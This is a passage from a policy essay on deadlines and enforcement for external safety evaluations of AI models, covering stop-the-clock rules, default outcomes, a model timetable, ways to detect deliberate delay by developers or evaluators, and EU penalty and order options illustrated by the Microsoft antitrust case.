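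Merger review is fairly similar to AI evaluation under a release gate, because the Commission depends on information the companies hold and they cannot merge until it has finished. If companies let the clock stop even when waiting costs them money, a developer whose model is already on sale will be much more willing to do so. The percentages are less useful as a forecast, because Ormosi's sample contains only problematic mergers and the Commission can order companies to answer, which a private evaluator cannot do.

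Some European countries, including Denmark, Hungary and Ireland, do not allow indefinite suspensions of merger reviews. But if approval follows automatically once the cap is reached, a company can get it just by waiting. For a 20-day evaluation, a cap of five business days in total seems reasonable, provided the default rule does not reward a developer for using them up. A suspension should begin only when the developer misses the deadline for answering a written request, and it should end when the full answer arrives. A staff shortage at the evaluator should never be grounds for a suspension. Each suspension also needs a dated record, since the parties may later disagree about who caused it.

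If the model is already on sale, the evaluator should still report on the original date what it has found by then, even if the deadline for the full evaluation is paused.

### Who may extend it

Under a release gate, an evaluator that can extend its own deadline has nearly as much power as one with no deadline. Requiring both parties to agree to an extension protects the developer, because the developer can refuse. But it doesn't protect the public when the model is already on sale, since an evaluator paid by the day and a developer that fears the findings may both want more time. Extensions therefore need the approval of someone who gains nothing from them, such as the regulator or a referee named in the contract.

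The timing of an extension request matters as much as who decides on it. In a second-phase merger review, the companies may ask for up to 20 more working days, but only by working day 15, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). The Commission can also propose an extension, with the companies' agreement. An early cut-off stops either side from using the last days before a launch to extract concessions. Uuk's proposal to allow extensions at any stage would remove this protection, but an evaluator that finds something alarming on day 18 needs a way to follow it up. The referee could allow a late request only if it is based on a new result that the evaluator describes in writing.

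A party can also gain time by withdrawing a submission and starting again. A&O Shearman reports that companies often withdraw a merger filing during the first review and resubmit it, which restarts the review period, and that in most cases they avoid an in-depth investigation. A developer could similarly withdraw a model just before an unwelcome finding and submit a slightly different version to another evaluator. To prevent this, the contract or regulation could require the developer to give the second evaluator the first one's results.

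### What happens if the deadline passes

In EU merger control, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) treats a merger as approved if the Commission has not made a decision by the deadline. This probably helps to explain why the Commission suspends the deadline so often.

For AI models, if approval is automatic on a fixed date, the developer again gains from a late start. In the running case, the gate would open on calendar day 28 even if the developer had given access 15 business days late. The evaluator would have five business days for testing, and the developer would save an expected $90 million on the illustrative figures, the same as with no gate. If the developer never gave access, the chance of a finding would fall to zero and the expected saving would rise to $120 million. Starting the 20-day count only when usable access is confirmed removes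 this gain. The developer could still use up testing time by answering the evaluator slowly, unless a stop-the-clock rule added the lost days back.

**Automatic refusal** removes the gain from a late start but gives the evaluator hold-up power. Suppose that on day 20 the evaluator could finish the report the next day but threatens to take two more weeks. On the illustrative figures, the earlier finish is worth about $130 million to the developer. A public body that cannot accept a higher fee is less likely to abuse this power, though it could still press for deeper access.

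Even an honest evaluator may work less urgently once the deadline has passed. The FDA had much less reason to hurry a drug that could no longer count toward its targets. Carpenter and colleagues found that, for priority drugs, the chance of approval fell nearly twelvefold between the sixth and eighth months of review.

**Release with restrictions** reduces what either side can gain from delay. The developer may launch on the due date, but only to vetted customers, for example, or without the abilities that the evaluator has yet to test. Suppose, again for illustration, that restricted sales earn $4 million a day, so that each day the evaluation runs past the due date costs the developer $6 million. If the developer gave the evaluator access 15 business days late, it would lose $126 million over 21 calendar days and still face the full test. If the evaluator stalled for a week, the developer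 would lose $42 million, compared with $70 million under automatic refusal.

Under this default, a developer that expects the findings to end its sales might prefer to continue restricted sales indefinitely, which would earn it $1.46 billion a year on these figures. The restrictions should therefore tighten after a set period if the developer is responsible for the delay. They must also address the specific danger that remains untested, since a cap on the number of customers does little if the model could help a single buyer build a weapon.

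The mildest default is to **publish an unfinished report**. On the due date, the evaluator publishes its findings so far, the tests it did not run and the number of days of usable access it had. This requires no power over the launch, so a voluntary contract can include it. It also weakens an evaluator's threat to hold back its report. But where there is no gate, publication deters a late start only if the gaps in the report would cost the developer more in lost business than the illustrative $90 million it saves by starting late. A detailed list of untested dangers could also help attackers decide where to probe, so the public version might name only broad areas while the regulator receives the full list.

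For an unreleased model, restricted release and an unfinished report work well together. The restrictions make delay expensive for the developer, and customers can learn from the report why the restrictions exist. For a model already on sale, the regulator can act on the unfinished report without waiting for the rest.

### A model timetable

The timetable below has a window of 20 business days. Testing takes the first 15, and the remaining five are for drafting and corrections. Preparation can overlap with the model's training, so it need not delay the launch.

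| Business day | Who acts | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 15 before the window | Developer | Notice of the planned launch, draft contract, documents and an early checkpoint |
| 10 before | Both | Signed contract, access checklist and test plan; any reduction in length settled |
| 2 before | Developer | Access open for a trial |
| 1 before | Evaluator | Confirmation of usable access, or the name of a missing item; silence counts as confirmation |
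| 1 | Evaluator | Window opens and testing starts |
| 5 | Evaluator | First results and a list of questions, which the developer answers within two business days |
| 10 | Developer | Last day to replace the model without adding five business days |
| 12 | Either party | Last ordinary day to request an extension of up to five business days |
| 14 | Referee | Decision on the extension |
| 15 | Evaluator | End of planned testing |
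| 17 | Evaluator | Draft report to the developer |
| 19 | Developer | Corrections and requests for redaction |
| 20 | Evaluator | Final findings; otherwise the default rule applies |
| 25 | Evaluator | Public report |

If the evaluator names a missing item, the window opens one business day after the developer supplies it, and every later date is postponed accordingly. A developer that leaves the model unchanged and meets its own deadlines risks at most one extension of five business days, and only if the referee agrees. If the developer answers late, the clock could be suspended for up to five more business days.

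The GPT-5.5 jailbreak showed that twenty days is not enough to also test a repaired model. The contract should allow five more business days for this, counted from the day the evaluator receives the repaired version. The extra testing should cover only the fault and anything the repair might have affected.

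## Telling deliberate delay from honest delay

A timetable shows who missed a date, but not why. If a developer opens access on 8 June instead of 1 June, the evaluator can't tell from the date alone whether the login failed or the developer held back a working one for a week.

### What each side knows

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "privacy problem", in which one party needs information that the other wants to keep private. That information includes what the other party is doing and how, the subject of most disputes about lateness.

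| Fact | Who knows it | What would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| When a testable version first existed | Developer | Dates of saved checkpoints; the day staff began using the model |
| How soon staff could have answered a question | Developer | The time the question reached the right engineer |
| Whether a failed login was an accident | Developer | Server records and fault reports |
| How long the planned tests take | Evaluator | Running times from earlier evaluations |
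| How many people worked on the tests, and when | Evaluator | Timesheets |
| Whether the tests were ready on the first day | Evaluator | Dates on the test software |

Embedding evaluators would help with the developer's half of the table. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for employee-level access because tests of the final checkpoint miss dangers that arise earlier. An evaluator with that access could also see when the developer saved each checkpoint. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly, which would reduce disputes about when a window opened.

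The developer would still not know how hard the evaluator was working. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that evaluators and AI companies have discussed letting company employees observe embedded teams. The observers would be there to prevent leaks, but they would also notice if half the team was absent.

### Logs and readiness statements

The construction industry has long argued over who made a project late. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a British guide to settling such disputes, notes that people assessing claims often lack records of what was late and why. It recommends that the parties agree, before signing the contract if possible, on what they will record and who will write, check and receive the records. It also recommends that they make the records as the work proceeds, limit progress records to facts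 and have both sides sign them where practical.

A shared log for a 20-day evaluation could be short, with one line for each request, reply, fault and change of model. The software should timestamp each entry and prevent either party from editing old ones. Entries should record events, such as "Rate limit fell to 10 requests a minute at 14:10", and leave out judgments about motive, such as "the developer is stalling".

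The log should leave out the content of the tests, because a developer that could read the tests might train its model to pass them. If the European Commission has had the developer's own logs switched off, the Commission's evaluator should keep a private record of when it could connect, in case of a dispute.

A log is of little use if the evaluator can't show it to anyone. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Evaluation contracts should therefore state that dates and durations are not confidential, and let a referee or regulator read the whole log.

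The log also starts too late to show whether a testable model existed a month earlier. The developer should therefore sign a readiness statement when it opens access. The statement would give the date of the first version that met the access checklist, the date staff began using the model for their own work, and the reason for any gap before the evaluator got access. If hundreds of engineers were using the model on 11 May, the developer would struggle to claim that nothing was testable on 1 June. It might still have needed time to prepare a version without refusals, but it could say so and give the date.

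Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. They could check a readiness date the same way. The evaluator should sign a matching statement saying how many people it assigned, from what date, and whether its tests were ready.

### Reasons, comparisons and staff reports

A developer's explanation for a delay is more credible if it comes before the deadline than after. If the developer reports a server fault on day 3, the evaluator can look at the error and perhaps suggest a way around it. By day 21, evidence of the fault may be gone, and the developer knows which excuses the records will support. Similarly, under the EU's procedural rules, a developer can get an extension only if it requests it, with reasons, before the time limit expires.

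The Society of Construction Law also wants early notice and discourages waiting to see how much harm a delay does. If a contractor asks for more time without giving enough information, the Society expects the decision-maker to grant only the minimum extension that the available facts justify. An evaluation contract could copy this rule, so that a party giving vague reasons would get less extra time without anyone having to allege bad faith.

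A party's past conduct gives another clue. Suppose a developer answered questions within one business day during its last three evaluations, but took six days after the evaluator reported an alarming result. The change is more suspicious than the six days alone, because some companies are always slow. For claims about lost productivity, the Society prefers a similar method called the "measured mile", which compares work during an undisturbed period with the same kind of work during a disrupted one. Comparing a developer's response times can mislead if the new questions are harder or the engineer who used to answer them has left. It also can't reveal delay by a developer that has stalled every evaluation.

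Staff can give direct evidence of motive, which dates cannot. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviews, access to decision logs and meeting notes, and protected channels and even rewards for whistleblowers. An engineer who knows that the login worked on 2 June could settle a dispute when the log is inconclusive. But an employee may hold a grudge, so an investigator should check what the employee says against the records. The evaluator's staff need a protected channel too, since one of them may know that their team spent its first week on another client.

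In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that assessors in its current pilots can ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance. That helps with interviews, but an employee who wants to report a deliberate delay needs a way to do so without the company knowing.

### Contracts that reveal real needs

A party's choice between contracts may also reveal what it knows, which economists call screening. Suppose an evaluator can choose between a contract that pays $2 million and allows 20 business days, and one that allows 15 business days and pays $2.4 million, minus $200,000 for each business day the evaluator is late. These figures are illustrative, like the others in the running case.

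An evaluator that needs only 15 days earns $400,000 more by choosing the short contract. One that needs 20 days would finish the short contract five days late and receive $1.4 million, so it earns more with the long one. Neither has to prove how long its tests take. Under a release gate, the short contract gets the model on sale seven calendar days sooner, which is worth $70 million to the developer.

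An evaluator might take the short contract and skip tests, so both contracts should require the same list of tests, and the evaluator should still be able to ask for more time if a result is alarming. For a model already on sale, a regulator would have to offer the choice of contracts, because a developer that fears the findings would not want to pay for speed.

Offering the developer a choice can also reveal whether it needs more time. It could open access on the agreed date and keep its launch date, or open access 10 business days later and launch 14 calendar days later. On the illustrative figures, the second option costs a developer with a finished model $140 million, but costs little if the model would not have been ready to sell anyway. This works only if the launch date is binding, because honest and stalling developers alike will take the extra days if they can still launch on time.

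### When both parties were late

Suppose testing should start on day 1 and the findings are due on day 20. The developer supplies the model three business days late, on day 4. The evaluator's testers arrive five days late, on day 6, so the findings will be ready on day 25. In the second week, the developer also takes four days to answer a question, but the testers have other work and lose no time.

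The first step is to find the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. The unanswered question was not on that path, so it had what construction planners call "float", meaning the answer could slip without delaying completion. The slow reply may still be evidence about the developer's conduct, but it did not delay the findings.

The next step is to remove each remaining delay in turn. Testing would still have started on day 6 if the developer had been on time, but it would have started on day 4 if the evaluator had been. The evaluator alone therefore caused the loss of days 4 and 5, while either party's lateness would have been enough to lose the first three days.

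Those three days are a concurrent delay. The Society gives almost the same example, in which a client fails to open a building site and the contractor has no workers ready to start. Under its approach, the contractor gets extra time for the overlap, but no compensation for costs it would have had anyway. The evaluator's deadline would move from day 20 to day 23. The evaluator could not charge for the three days of waiting, and would be responsible for the last two days of lateness.

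The answer changes if the two delays start at different times. Suppose the model is available on day 1 but goes offline on days 3 and 4, while the testers still arrive on day 6. The Society would hold the evaluator responsible for all five days, because the testers' late arrival would have made the findings five days late anyway. It acknowledges that some older English appeal decisions may support treating both parties as causes. A 2018 Court of Appeal judgment defined concurrent delay differently from the Society, as an overrun with two or more causes of "approximately equal causative potency", according to CMS's *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in England*. A contract should state which rule applies.

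Evaluations need more precise records than building projects do. The Society warns that delay analysis is rarely accurate even to within a few days. A three-day error may not matter much on a two-year project, but it is 15% of a 20-day window, so the log should record time in hours.

Dividing the blame also doesn't restore lost testing time. The evaluator should get its full testing window no matter who was at fault, and the division should affect only what each party pays. If the model is already on sale and both parties benefit from delay, a regulator should not let either party's lateness excuse the other's, because both could then escape responsibility by being late.

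### When a party withholds evidence

An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it failed, without good reason, to produce evidence it controls. The reasoning is that a developer with a record proving its innocence would normally produce it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw such inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that there be a fair process for resolving disagreements.

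The European Union's anti-dumping law, which covers imports sold at unfairly low prices, has a detailed rule on missing evidence. An exporter may be the only party that knows its own costs and prices. If it refuses access to necessary information, doesn't provide it on time or significantly impedes the investigation, the European Commission may decide on the "facts available", which can include information from the original complaint. The result may be less favourable to the exporter than if it had cooperated.

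The rule protects honest companies in several ways. The Commission must warn them of the consequences of not cooperating. It may not disregard imperfect information if the company did its best, the information arrived on time, and the Commission can verify it and use it without undue difficulty. If the Commission rejects evidence, it must give its reasons and allow the company to explain. It must also check the substitute facts against independent sources where practicable.

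The procedural rules for the AI Act contain no general power of this kind. The nearest equivalent covers only confidentiality claims that a company fails to justify. A new rule could let an authority set the readiness date if a developer refused to give one. The authority could use the day the developer's staff began working with the model, after giving the developer a chance to correct the date.

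An adverse inference should concern only what the missing evidence would have shown. A developer that hides its readiness date may have had the model ready early, but the missing date is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. A developer may also have an honest reason to withhold a document, such as protecting a trade secret. It should be able to show the document privately to a neutral referee, and an adverse inference would be fair if it refused.

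### How much a missing log proves

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of missed deadlines are deliberate, and that the responsible party's log is missing in 70% of the deliberate cases and 20% of the honest ones. Out of 100 missed deadlines, the log would be missing in 14 of the 20 deliberate cases and 16 of the 80 honest ones. A missing log therefore raises the probability that the delay was deliberate from 20% to 14 in 30, or about 47%.

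A second sign of equal strength, such as a refusal to sign a readiness statement, would appear in 70% of the 14 deliberate cases (9.8) and 20% of the 16 honest ones (3.2). The probability of intent would then be 9.8 out of 13, or 75%. A complete log is evidence against intent and lowers the original 20% probability to about 9%.

The second step works only if the two signs are independent. A disorganised project manager might both lose the log and forget the statement. If the same failure always produced both signs, the second sign would leave the probability at 47%.

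The probability that a delay was deliberate also depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 5% of missed deadlines were deliberate, a missing log would raise that probability to 16%. An investigator should therefore ask first who gained from the delay. The starting figure should be lower for a developer that loses $10 million a day under a release gate than for one that is still selling a model it expects to fail the evaluation.

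Parties that delay on purpose will take care to keep a log once a missing one counts against them. If the log were missing in only 30% of deliberate cases, its absence would raise the probability that a delay was deliberate from 20% to 27%. The log would still be useful, since a party that kept one would have to record its own delay or falsify an entry.

### Small charges and large penalties

Many civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than not. On the illustrative figures, one missing log falls just short of that standard and two independent signs meet it. But about 3 of the 13 parties showing both signs would be honest, which is too many for a penalty that could cost a company many days of profit or put an evaluator out of business. Requiring both signs would also miss about half of the 20 deliberate delays.

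It makes sense for the proof required to depend on the size of the charge. A small charge can rest on strict liability, meaning a party owes money if it misses a deadline, whatever its reason, unless it had an extension or the other party caused the delay. Construction contracts often work this way. The Society notes that a claim for agreed damages typically requires only a finding that the completion date has passed, not a detailed analysis. The charge applies to every unexcused delay, including deliberate delays that nobody could prove were deliberate, and imposing it doesn't involve an accusation of dishonesty.

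A small charge will not deter a developer that gains $6 million from each business day of lateness, as in the running case without a gate. Deterrence would take a large penalty, and whoever seeks one should have to prove intent. The best evidence would be direct, such as a message telling staff to hold back a working login. The party that holds the records should have to produce them, but failure to do so should count as one piece of evidence, not automatic proof.

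Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" fails to give access. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the developer planned the delay, but an unavoidable failure should not lead to a fine. When it sets the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so evidence of intent could still justify a larger fine.

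### Do strict rules punish caution?

Some delays make an evaluation safer or better. A developer may postpone access because it has found a security flaw in the test environment, and an evaluator may need three more days to rerun a test that gave an alarming result. If every delay incurs a charge, the developer may provide access through an unsafe connection and the evaluator may leave the result unchecked. In the illustrative figures, 80 of every 100 parties that missed a deadline would be honest, so a strict charge could fall mostly on honest parties.

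Early notice resolves much of this objection. A party that explains a safety problem before the deadline can get an extension and owe nothing. If the problem appears on the last day, the party should have one business day to report it. An evaluator can also deliver its findings so far on time and continue to investigate the alarming result. The charge then falls mainly on parties that said nothing, which an honest party can usually avoid by sending a short message.

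Some unfairness would remain, because a referee may wrongly refuse an extension and a small nonprofit has fewer people to keep records. The charge should therefore be proportionate to what each party can afford, since a developer could earn in a minute what the evaluator pays one of its testers in a week.

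## Penalties and orders for developers

If a developer gains millions of dollars a day by stalling, stopping it requires either a penalty larger than the gain or an order that removes the gain.

### How large a penalty has to be

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) assumed that an offender compares the gain from breaking a rule with the penalty multiplied by the probability of being penalised. *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) builds on the same comparison. To deter such an offender, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the probability of being penalised.

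In the running example, which uses illustrative figures, a developer with a model already on sale gains an expected $4 million for each day it stalls. If it has a 50% chance of being penalised, the penalty must be at least $8 million a day to offset that gain.

A probability of 50% is not especially pessimistic. If a regulator has a 90% chance of noticing the delay, a 70% chance of deciding to act and an 80% chance of winning in court, the combined probability is about 50%.

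The $4 million is an average. A developer that knows of a fault, and expects a full test to catch it 80% of the time, gains $8 million a day, so deterring it would take a penalty of $16 million a day at the same probability of being penalized. The regulator can't tell this developer from an average one, so a penalty designed for the average developer will fail to deter the one whose model most needs testing.

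In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim or the Gain to the Injurer?* (1994), Polinsky and Shavell gave a reason to base penalties on harm rather than gain. If a regulator slightly underestimates the gain, a penalty based on that estimate deters nobody. A penalty based on harm leaves a margin for error whenever the harm is much larger than the gain, as it could be with a dangerous model. But the regulator may need the results of the delayed evaluation to estimate the harm.

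### Single fines and daily penalties

The table applies the rule to the average developer in the running case, whose turnover is $100 million a day. All results are illustrative. The Illinois penalty is for missing a compliance audit, not for delaying a model test, and is included only to give a sense of scale.

| Penalty | Amount | If the developer is certain to pay | If it has a 50% chance of paying |
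|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine of 3% of yearly turnover | $1.095 billion | Stalling pays after 274 days | Stalling pays after 137 days |
| Daily penalty of 5% of daily turnover | $5 million a day | Stalling loses $1 million a day | Stalling gains $1.5 million a day |
| Daily penalty of 8% of daily turnover | $8 million a day | Stalling loses $4 million a day | Stalling breaks even |
| Illinois maximum for a first violation | $1 million | Stalling pays after 6 hours | Stalling pays after 3 hours |

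The EU's AI Act caps the fine for a developer this size at 3% of yearly turnover, or about 11 days' worth. That is easily enough to deter a delay of a few weeks. But a developer that has already stalled long enough to face the maximum fine can't be fined more for continuing.

A single fine works better against a late start to an evaluation before a fixed launch, because the developer's gain is also a single sum. In the running case without a release gate, the developer saves an expected $90 million by giving access 15 business days late. If the chance of being fined is 50%, an illustrative fine of $180 million would cancel that gain, and a fine of $360 million would cancel the gain of a developer that knows its model is faulty. Both fines are well below the 3% maximum, though it is disputed whether the EU can act before launch.

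A periodic penalty accrues for each day a party disobeys an order. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to Article 76 in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. In the running case, that is $5 million a day, which deters the average developer if payment is certain, but not if the probability of payment is below 80%.

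An order makes a penalty for delay considerably more likely. Without one, a regulator has to show that the delay was unreasonable, but a developer ordered to open access by 12 June has plainly disobeyed if the login doesn't work on 13 June. Even so, a penalty of $5 million a day would not deter a developer that gains $8 million a day from delay because it knows its model is faulty.

Both percentages also apply to turnover in the previous financial year. If a developer's turnover has doubled since then, a 5% ceiling equals 2.5% of its current daily turnover.

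### The gap in EU law

A daily penalty would suit a stalled evaluation of a model already on sale, but the AI Act may not allow one. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider "in fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but the article only gives it the power to impose fines.

In April 2026, while the Commission's procedural rules were still a draft, Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft stated the grounds for a periodic penalty, the procedure for imposing it or the maximum amount. He contrasted this with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which both have express provisions. He asked the Commission to fill the gap because a single fine may not make a developer that is still breaking the rules comply promptly.

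The final regulation, adopted in July, did not fill this gap. Periodic penalties appear only in Articles 10 and 11, which limit how long the European Commission has to impose and collect penalties. The recitals, which give the reasons for the rules, discuss only fines and don't explain the omission.

The Commission could point to a recital of the AI Act, which says developers' duties should be enforceable "inter alia, by means of fines", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. "Inter alia" means "among other things", so fines are not the only tool. But a recital helps courts interpret a law and does not normally create a power to punish. The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale would be enough to explain the words "inter alia".

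Uuk's remedy may not be enough either, because Article 101 lets the Commission write procedural rules for decisions on fines, and a court could well find that a new daily penalty exceeds that power. It would be safer for the EU's legislators to amend Article 101.

Ireland's law for enforcing the Digital Services Act shows what a complete provision could look like. Irish Statute Book's *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024) requires an investigator who wants to impose a daily penalty to give the company a notice that specifies the obligation, supplies all relevant information about it and states the date for compliance. Elsewhere, the Act requires the regulator to invite written submissions from the company and caps the daily sum at 5% of average daily turnover.

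Until the law changes, the Commission could get some of the same effect from an ordinary fine, because Article 101 requires it to consider how long an infringement lasted. When it demands access, it could announce that it intends to calculate any fine at a stated daily rate. At $8 million a day, the developer in the illustrative case would reach the 3% maximum on day 137. Further delay would add nothing to the fine, so the Commission would need another measure in place by then.

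### How daily penalties worked against Microsoft

EU competition law provides for periodic penalties, and the European Commission's long dispute with Microsoft shows how they work against a large technology company. In March 2004, the Commission found that Microsoft had broken competition law by withholding information that rivals needed to make their server software work fully with Windows. It fined the company €497 million and gave it 120 days to make the information available on reasonable terms.

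Microsoft asked a court to suspend the order, and the Commission held off enforcing it until the court refused in December 2004. In November 2005, the Commission set a new deadline of 15 December, with a penalty of up to €2 million a day if Microsoft missed it. The table shows how the penalties grew, according to the European Commission's 2008 decision, with the daily averages and a court's 2012 reduction added.

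| Period of non-compliance | Days | Daily maximum | Final sum | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006 | 187 | €2 million | €280.5 million | €1.5 million |
| 21 June 2006 to 21 October 2007 | 488 | €2 million, then €3 million from 1 August 2006 | €899 million, reduced to €860 million | €1.84 million, reduced to €1.76 million |

The first sum was for incomplete technical documents. The Commission treated this as the more serious of two failures and charged €1.5 million of the possible €2 million a day for it, according to its press release *12 juli* (2006). The second sum was for unreasonable prices. Microsoft first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue in return for the information. In May 2007 it cut this to 0.5% for sales in Europe, and in October it switched to a flat fee of €10,000, according to MC Press Online's *European Commission Imposes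 $1.3 Billion Penalty on Microsoft*.

The penalties were barely reduced in court. In 2012, the EU's General Court cut the second penalty by 4% because the Commission had allowed Microsoft to keep some restrictions on open-source products until September 2007, according to Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced* (2012). The ruling was the court's first on a penalty payment for disobeying an order to end an antitrust violation, according to the European Commission (2012).

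It is harder to say whether the penalties made Microsoft comply. The May price cut came less than three months after the Commission sent formal objections, which suggests the threat had some effect. But Microsoft fully complied five weeks after losing its appeal against the original 2004 decision, and that defeat may have mattered more.

The delay also lasted long enough to harm competition. Microsoft took nearly three years to comply after the court refused to suspend the order. The company held 74% of the market for this kind of server software in 2005, and its share rose in both of the next two years. In that time, according to the Commission's evidence, no direct competitor took a licence to develop a rival product.

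The penalties may have been too low to deter delay. Microsoft's sales in that market came to about $12.5 million a day in 2005, and the second penalty averaged about $2.4 million a day before the court reduced it. Whether Microsoft lost money by waiting depends on how much of that business the delay protected, which is unknown.

The Commission could have charged Microsoft up to 5% of its daily turnover, or €5.37 million a day, but the second penalty averaged only 1.7%. On the illustrative figures, the same rate would cost the developer in the running case about $1.7 million a day, less than half of what it gains by stalling. The second penalty was also only about 63% of what the Commission's own daily maximums would have allowed. If the developer expected a similar discount on a penalty of $5 million a day, it would plan on paying about $3.2 million a day and keep stalling.

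Two features of the case would be useful in an AI law. The Commission judged Microsoft by results, deciding that "mere fruitless efforts to comply need not be taken into account". It also relied on a technical expert, called a monitoring trustee, chosen from a shortlist Microsoft proposed. Microsoft could read the expert's reports, so it could not easily claim not to know what was wrong.

The procedure was slow, however. One decision set the daily rate and a later one set the total, so Microsoft learned the amount of the second penalty only four months after it complied. An AI regulator could send the developer a running total every week and collect part of the money while the delay continued.

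### What a regulator can order

An access order should specify the required result precisely enough for an outsider to check it. For example, it could require the developer to supply a named version of the model, without refusals, at 100 requests a minute, by noon on 12 June. The order should also start the 20-business-day window only when the access works.

**Preservation orders** stop a developer from deleting or altering what the evaluator needs to examine. Developers replace models quickly, so a developer that stalled for a few months could claim that the disputed version was obsolete. The order should cover the saved model, its standing instructions, its safeguards and the records of when each version was on sale. It costs the developer little compared with the other orders in this section because it mostly requires storage, so a regulator can issue it at the start, before knowing whether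 anyone is at fault.

Illinois has a narrower rule. According to the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer must keep an unredacted copy of its audit report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward, and must keep any information it redacts from published documents for five years. Neither rule requires it to keep the model. The EU's procedural regulation doesn't mention preservation either, though the Commission could arguably make it a condition of access.

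**Suspending sales** removes the reason to stall. A developer whose sales are suspended until the evaluation ends earns nothing while it waits. On the illustrative figures, finishing gives it a 60% chance of earning $10 million a day again, so each day of stalling costs it an expected $6 million. A developer certain that its model will fail may still refuse to cooperate, but the model stays off the market in the meantime.

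A partial restriction is a weaker deterrent. If restricted sales earn the illustrative $4 million a day, the average developer still does better by finishing the evaluation, but a developer that knows its model is faulty will keep stalling because it expects only $2 million a day from finishing.

If the regulator wrongly suspended sales of a sound model for thirty days, the developer would lose $300 million on the illustrative figures, and businesses that had built products on the model would also suffer. The developer should therefore get a hearing within days. If missing access was the only ground, the suspension should end once the evaluator has working access and has tested the model for a set period without finding anything alarming. Lifting it as soon as access was restored would let the developer go back to stalling.

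The EU's procedural regulation provides for interim measures only before the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. Uuk called this limit arbitrary and asked the Commission to remove it, but the final text keeps it. The Commission should decide on interim measures before opening such proceedings, because afterwards it may have to rely on its separate power to restrict a model under Article 93.

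The mildest order requires the developer to **publish its failure to meet the access deadline**. A notice on the model's sales page could give the deadline, the date the developer met it (if it has) and what is still missing. This warns customers without revealing how to misuse the model. On the illustrative figures, publicity alone would deter the average developer only if it cost the developer more than $4 million a day, or 40% of the model's profit. It might cost that much if the model is sold mainly to banks and governments, but consumers would probably ignore the notice.

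The EU's procedural regulation has no rule on publishing evaluation results or the progress of a case. Uuk proposed that the Commission publish summaries of its findings when an evaluation ends. These summaries would eventually help customers, but a developer could postpone them by delaying the evaluation. The public therefore also needs a notice when a deadline passes.

### When an order works better than a fine

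A developer that is willing to pay a fine can go on delaying. A fine is acceptable when the regulator knows roughly what the delay is worth to the developer and can charge more than that. The regulator often can't set such a fine for an unfinished safety evaluation, because the gain from delay depends on what the developer privately knows about its model, but a suspension works without that information.

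Orders are also better than fines when the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay. If a model could help someone cause $100 billion of damage, a developer with a yearly turnover of $36.5 billion (the illustrative figure) could not cover it. Its shareholders would lose at most the value of their company, so even a fine equal to the harm would deter them less than it should.

Fines also cannot replace an evaluation's findings, because a regulator that collected $1 billion from a developer would still not know whether the model was dangerous.

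A fine works better than an order when there is nothing left to order. If a developer gave an evaluator late access before a launch and the evaluator has since completed a full test, an access order would achieve nothing, but a fine would discourage the developer from delaying access to its next model. The European Commission used a single fine in this way in 2013, after Microsoft broke a commitment that the Commission had made binding. The Commission considered the gravity and duration of the breach, and treated Microsoft's cooperation as a mitigating circumstance.

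Most orders still need a penalty for disobedience. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer for disobeying a measure under Article 93. A developer that refused access and then ignored a sales restriction would have committed two infringements, although it is unclear whether the Commission could fine it up to 3% of turnover for each.

### Would developers leave the market?

Heavy penalties might lead a developer to withdraw its model from the jurisdiction that imposes them. Microsoft paid its penalties and stayed in the European market, but it was a dominant company selling products that European businesses already used, so its case is weak evidence of how an AI developer would decide where to sell a new model.

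Suppose that 20% of the developer's profit comes from the EU, or $2 million of the $10 million a day. If a bad finding would end sales only in the EU, the developer should cooperate. It would keep $8 million a day from elsewhere and have a 60% chance of keeping the other $2 million, for an expected total of $9.2 million a day. Leaving the EU would guarantee it only the $8 million.

If a bad finding would end sales everywhere, however, cooperating is worth an expected $6 million a day, while leaving the EU is still worth $8 million if it stops the evaluation. The developer would do better to leave whenever the EU's share of its profit is smaller than the chance of a bad finding. A weak penalty would not solve this problem, because the developer would then stay and delay the evaluation.

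The objection that a developer might leave is therefore serious for a small market whose regulator acts alone. The regulator could make leaving less attractive by announcing that the developer had withdrawn with an access order outstanding, and by sending the order to regulators elsewhere. Customers in other countries could then ask the developer why it left. The withdrawal would also protect some people in the territory, though not those who could still reach the model through a foreign service.

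A developer that leaves still owes any fine for past conduct. But large penalties for honest mistakes could drive away developers with sound models, which is a good reason to reserve large penalties for developers that have disobeyed a clear order or deliberately withheld access.

### Would developers hide model versions?

A developer that faces a large penalty for late access might instead give the evaluator a safer version than the one it sells. If the regulator detects only one in five of these substitutions, the deterrence rule requires a penalty of $20 million a day under the illustrative figures, which is four times the 5% ceiling.

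Substitution therefore needs to be easier to detect. When it receives a preservation order, the developer could file a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code that is calculated from the model file and changes if the file is altered. The evaluator could later use the hash to confirm that it had received the same file. The hash would not prove that customers had been using that file, so the evaluator should also send the same questions to the model it received and to the public service, then compare the answers. Differences would need an explanation but would not prove substitution, since a model can give varying answers to the same question.

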